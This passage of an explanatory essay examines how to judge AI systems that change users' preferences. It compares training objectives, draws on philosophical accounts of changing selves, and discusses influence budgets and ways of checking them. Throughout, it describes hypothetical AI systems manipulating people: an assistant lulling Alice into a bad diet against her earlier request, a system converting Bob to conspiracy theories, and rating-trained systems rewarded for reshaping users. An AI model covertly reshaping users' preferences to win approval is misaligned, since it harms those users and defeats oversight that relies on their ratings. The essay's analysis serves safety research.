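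The **privileged** objective uses whichever state of mind somebody has judged to be the right one, such as Bob's before his conversion. A more ambitious version, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This would correct for ignorance as well as manipulation, but nobody can put Alice into that state and ask her. Someone also has to decide what the ideal conditions are, and that is partly a matter of preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, not when they reflect calmly. Even a defensible choice can backfire, since privileging Derek's ambition would turn him into someone who doesn't share it.

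### A record that moves with the person

The **real-time** objective scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This protects Derek, because the unhappy poet's scores count, but it fails Bob, because the converted Bob's high scores soon outweigh the original Bob's objection.

The **final** objective judges everything by the person's last preferences. This is useful because people often learn what they want by living with the results, but it also means the system gains a lot by choosing what those preferences will be. Converting Bob takes three steps to become worthwhile under the real-time objective but only one under the final objective, because the converted Bob rates his conversion at 100, while the unconverted Bob would have rated being left alone at only 10. For Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop, so that he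 ends up with his old ambition and approves of the poetry in hindsight.

Carroll and colleagues say that standard training on human ratings resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. They add that this depends on how one divides up the steps. If each reply counts as a separate step, the same training looks myopic.

The main appeal of a **myopic** system is that it can't give up anything now in order to change someone for later. It would leave the original Bob alone, but it would also keep a converted Bob converted and push Derek into poetry because he starts out keen. It may also be less short-sighted than it looks. Suppose a recommender always picks the video predicted to most increase the chance that a user is still subscribed next year. Each choice looks like a single step, but if developers keep retraining the predictor on the results, the system can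 end up acting like one that plans a year ahead.

### A baseline without the system

The **natural shifts** objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. It allows for people growing up and changing their minds, so it avoids the simplest kind of lock-in. But it doesn't help Derek, because without the assistant he would still be dreaming of poetry, and those preferences favour pushing him into it.

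The **constrained** objective lets the system satisfy people's current preferences at each moment, but only if those preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects both men, but it rules out a good therapist as well as a bad recommender. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

### Agreement among every self

One proposal, ParetoUD, allows a system to change people only if every self it could produce would prefer the result to inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. Its advantages are that no self ends up worse off than under inaction, and nobody has to compare one self's scores with another's.

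This rule works when the selves broadly agree. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad to have become either, and all of the selves think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the assistant to push in either direction, but it doesn't determine which, so an arbitrary choice by the assistant could settle Taylor's career.

There is no such agreement in Bob's case. By his original scores, each conspiracy theory is 110 points worse than doing nothing (−100 instead of 10), so he vetoes any policy that includes one. Doing nothing always passes, because it can't be worse than itself, and here it is the only policy that passes.

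The veto also extends to selves who may never exist. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who loathes vegetables, that possible Alice could veto a salad suggestion today. Adding a self can only remove policies from the permitted list, so a system that can change people in more ways is allowed to do less for them. This caution may be sensible for a very persuasive system, but it would make the system nearly useless.

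Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer, has the same scores as Bob. Any rule that uses his initial scores to stop an AI from influencing him will also stop the trainer from getting her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general formula based on these scores is sure to give the right answer in both cases. To treat the two differently, a checker needs to know something else about what happened.

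### Alice's diet and the philosophy of changing selves

Philosophers disagree about what that something else is, and they would also disagree about Alice's case. Her assistant soothed her worries and so made her content to eat badly, even though she had asked it to refuse her unhealthy food.

In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and doubts Parfit's case for it. If the thesis is right, Alice's original request has no force of its own once she has stopped caring about it. This simple version of the thesis doesn't depend on why she stopped, so it would apply equally if a doctor had changed her mind with good evidence.

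But Parfit also gives a reason to distrust the final Alice. He imagines waking up in hospital, unsure whether he suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today. He would much prefer to have suffered the ten hours, and thinks most people would agree. In another case he learns that he has just been through a month of agony he can't remember, and feels "complete indifference" to the pain. If Alice's diet gave her a painful illness that is now over, she may rate the assistant higher than she would if the illness were still to come. A checker who relies on hindsight will therefore tend to undercount past suffering.

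Elster raises another objection in *Sour Grapes*. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because an unconscious drive brings the fox's desires into line with what he can get. If people could adapt without limit, any action would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would be no guide to what to do. Alice's case is somewhat different, because she can still get vegetables and the assistant changed her preferences. But they also changed without her noticing, so on Elster's view her contentment is poor evidence that the assistant served her.

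The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values, as having a child often does. According to Carroll and colleagues, she argues that nobody has a rational basis for deciding whether to have such an experience, because it would change the values they would use to decide. Losing a worry about diet may be too small a change to count, but if it does count, neither the earlier nor the later Alice can decide for the other whether she should change.

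Pettigrew (2018) is more hopeful in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He argues that someone facing a choice that may change their values, such as whether to adopt a child, should take a weighted average of the values of their different selves. Suppose the original Alice gives her new life −10 compared with the old one, and the later Alice gives it +6. If the original Alice has weight w, the average is −10w + 6(1 − w), which is positive only if w is below 0.375. The method makes the disagreement explicit, but the verdict depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues also worry that someone who chose new weights at every decision would keep abandoning their own plans.

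In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses the problem that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Carroll and colleagues report that his alternative requires approval both before and after the nudge, and that this approval should be an overall judgement that already gives some weight to the person's other selves. Nudging a tired Diana could pass this test if she resents the nudge but accepts, all things considered, that she will be glad of it. Alice's assistant almost certainly fails, because she had told it in advance not to give in.

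### Judging how the change came about

Bob and Diana differ in how they change as well as in where they end up. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference that a checker could ask about. One is about what people want to want, as when someone has a racist instinct and wishes they didn't. The other is about which methods may be used to change what they want. Most people accept learning and deliberate self-improvement but would object to subliminal messages or induced addiction. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence is wrong because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it gives them.

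By this standard, it matters whether Alice knew that the assistant was soothing her, and why. If it had told her that she seemed unhappy and offered to stop mentioning vegetables, she could have refused. But her own account isn't enough, because people are bad at noticing influence, as the autocomplete trials showed. Preferences about preferences can also be weak, and Franklin and colleagues caution that a faint wish to be a different sort of person shouldn't automatically override a strong desire.

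Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* gives AI systems a duty not to cause illegitimate changes in people's values and a duty not to prevent legitimate ones. The second duty rules out locking people into their current values. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how the change came about, not on what the new value is. Someone who suspects that she is missing something in jazz, and goes to concerts until she loves it, steers her own change and could stop at any time. Someone whom a cult drugs and indoctrinates into loving jazz can do neither. A person whose video feed slowly fills with jazz is somewhere in between.

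This test explains why Alice's assistant seems worse than a persuasive friend. But Alice originally asked the assistant to refuse her later, which would make it harder for her to change course. If a change is legitimate only when the person is able to stop, an assistant that kept its promise might also be at fault. People often make such arrangements, for example by asking a friend to hide their cigarettes, so a good test would have to allow limits that people choose for themselves.

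### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran try to turn such concerns into five conditions that a system must meet while it serves people. The system should avoid creating conflict between a person's layers of preference, and the person should endorse the result afterwards. The system should also limit its influence on them, avoid increasing their factual errors, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

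Some of these are easy to satisfy for the wrong reason. Alice endorses the result. She used to want chips while valuing her health, and now that she has stopped worrying about her health, her preferences conflict less than before. The condition on factual errors would catch the assistant if it had told her that diet doesn't affect health, but not if it had merely been kind. Most of the work therefore falls to the limit on influence, which compares the person's preferences under the system with their preferences under some baseline:

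Δ(t) = d(average θₜ with the system, average θₜ under the baseline)

Here d measures distance. The system must keep Δ(t) below a single-step limit at every step and keep the sum of Δ(t) over all steps below a budget B.

The cookery app, for example, gradually raised the number of cookery videos its users wanted from 10 in every hundred towards 20. With successive versions, the distance from the baseline is 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10. The app never exceeds a single-step limit of 10. But the distances add up to just over 50 by the seventh version, so it would exceed a budget of 50 when it had almost stopped changing what its users wanted.

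This happens because the sum counts a lasting change again at every step. A tutor who gives someone a small, permanent love of reading will eventually use up any fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran describe the single-step limit as a limit on speed, but as written it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time. A sudden jump of 9 therefore passes, while a gradual drift to 11 doesn't. To limit speed, a checker would need to measure how much Δ changes from one step to the next.

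The formula also compares averages, so it measures zero influence if a system is equally likely to push someone 20 points towards a political party or 20 points away from it. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

### Who sets the limit, and how anyone would measure it

Kanwal and Tran leave open both the size of the budget and the choice of baseline. They think systems that persist, adapt to individuals and influence them strongly should face stricter requirements, but they don't say who should decide. Users are the obvious candidates, though a system that can change what they want can probably also change how much influence they accept. A company knows its product best but may earn more from a generous limit. A regulator is more independent but would struggle to find one number that suits both a language course and a betting app.

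The choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the influence budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system may be best compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. Under that baseline, a system that changed pupils exactly as much as a tutor does would count as having no influence. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences are harmful, as with addiction. Measured against that baseline, a system that left an addict's preferences unchanged would use none of its budget.

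Nobody can observe θ directly either, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation. A checker could offer people the same ten menus before they get a diet assistant and again six months later. If users go from choosing 8 healthy dishes to 4, while similar people without the assistant go from 8 to 7, the assistant's estimated effect is (8 − 4) − (8 − 7) = 3 fewer healthy dishes.

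But the result might be the same whether users had stopped caring about their health or had come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the other dishes were just as good for them, so the checker would have to ask about their beliefs separately. The menus also test only people's passing wants, not their goals or values.

### People manage without a theory

Demanding any rule may be a mistake. Teachers change what their pupils enjoy, and patients often go to therapy to stop wanting something. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a unified theory of changing selves. Societies also hold elections, even though theorists have proved that no voting method has every desirable property. On this view, AI systems need only make acceptable trade-offs, and a system that refused to influence anyone would be useless as a tutor or therapist. Kanwal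 and Tran agree that influence is natural and unavoidable.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a perfect formula before letting a chatbot recommend a book, but it is less reassuring about systems that learn from ratings. People don't have a theory, but they have consent forms, professional rules, and colleagues and relatives who notice when something is wrong. A therapist who made patients dependent on her might see a few dozen people a week, and some of them would talk to each other. A chatbot can try many approaches on millions of people, and training will keep the ones that score well whether or not anyone understands why they work. Human practice is a reason to accept rough standards for AI, but it also suggests that someone must be able to apply them.

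### What a checker could do now

Developers could ask people what they want before they start using a system, and record their answers with the date and their reasons. Without that record, there may be nothing to compare their later preferences with. Asking twice before they start would show how much their answers vary without the system. If Alice's rating of how much she cares about her diet moves by 5 points from one week to the next before she uses the assistant, a drop of 4 afterwards is little evidence that the assistant changed her preferences.

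It is still hard to tell real change from random variation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people's moral choices about who should receive a kidney and finds signs of several kinds of change. Some people may have worked out their views as they answered, in which case their later choices are the better guide, so developers should give them more weight. If the variation is random, developers should use methods that tolerate noise. A checker who mistakes someone's considered new view for noise will hold them to the old one. Dated records also leave out what people didn't know they wanted, such as the clinic's field for interpreters.

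Comparing users with a group that doesn't have the system helps separate changes in preferences caused by the system from those with other causes, though such a group gets harder to find as the system spreads. The comparison gives the average effect, but it can't establish whether the change was good or which individuals changed because of the system. Giving new users access at randomly chosen dates would provide a comparison group for a while without permanently denying anyone access.

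People should also review the result themselves. They can report that they have learned something, or that the system uncovered a need they had always had, which neither of the other methods can establish. To reduce the system's influence on the review, the checker could hold it after people have spent a few weeks without the system, and show them their original answers and reasons. The review would still miss anyone who had left. It would also be weak where the change is deep, since a few weeks away may not restore values that people have lost.

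A checker with all three could publish two scores for a system, one against people's dated answers and one against their later reviews. If the later score is much higher and the comparison group hasn't moved, some of the users' approval probably comes from the system having changed them. Diana's trainer would produce the same pattern as Alice's assistant, so someone would still have to read the conversations and ask both women what they had agreed to.
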